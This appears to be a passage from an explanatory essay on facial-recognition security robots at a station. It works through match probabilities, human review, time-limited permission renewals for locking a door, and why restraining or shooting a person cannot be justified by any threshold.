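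Suppose the man at the station scores 64. The match is at least 53 percent likely to be right, so the robot sends his picture to the control room without the score or the name. One reviewer answers "same" after 20 seconds, which raises the probability to 77 percent, and the robot starts to follow him at a distance. A second reviewer also answers "same", which raises it to 82 percent. When he reaches the exit, with about 20 people nearby, the door locks. If either reviewer had still been looking, the door would have stayed open.

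An operator then asks him over the intercom for his name. He gives a different name from the one in the record and holds up a work pass and a bank card in that name. If half of wrongly matched people could do this, but only one wanted person in 50, the probability that he is the wanted person falls to 15 percent. That could still justify asking who he is, but he has already answered, so the door opens and the robot leaves him alone.

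His clearance has to reach every other robot that uses the watchlist, or the next one will start again. The Baltimore case is a reason not to send it as a message that people or machines might miss. A safer design gives the robot permission to act for only three seconds at a time, and the control room's computer keeps renewing it. The renewals end if someone cancels the alert or the link breaks. When the link returns, the robot must start with a new match. Staff who want to call the police about an alert should have to do it through the live record, which shows whether someone has cancelled it, and never from a screenshot.

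A wanted man could escape by jamming the signal or pressing the release button. The company has to accept that risk, because the lock was only meant to cause a minute's delay and the same button lets a crowd out in a fire.

### Actions that no threshold can authorize

If 50 people are near the exit, *H* reaches 1 and the required probability reaches 100 percent. The robot should then leave the door open, however good the match is.

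If one hold in 100 injures someone, the machine must be 100 percent sure of a person's identity before restraining them. To be 95 percent confident that the injury rate is below one in 200, testers would need about 600 holds without an injury, on people who struggle as frightened passengers do. Willing volunteers would be a poor substitute for them, and no maker of a security robot has published such a record.

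Even a robot that could restrain a man gently would lack the evidence to justify it. A match checked by two reviewers makes it 82 percent likely that he is the wanted man, and the quickest ways to raise that figure are to ask his name or take his fingerprints. If he cooperates, there is little need to restrain him. If he refuses, the robot would have to hold him before it had enough evidence to justify doing so. A ticket in his name, scanned a minute earlier, could supply the missing evidence of identity, but someone would still have to check that the warrant is valid. By then an officer who can talk to him may have arrived.

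The required probability for a robot that shoots was 99.9 percent in the earlier table. At this station, that means fewer than one false alert in 1.2 million passers-by. Even with a watchlist ten times the normal size, testers would need to test about 360,000 different people without a false alert to demonstrate this. Passing that test would not rule out a wrong photograph on the watchlist, and a perfect match would not show whether the person had their hands up.
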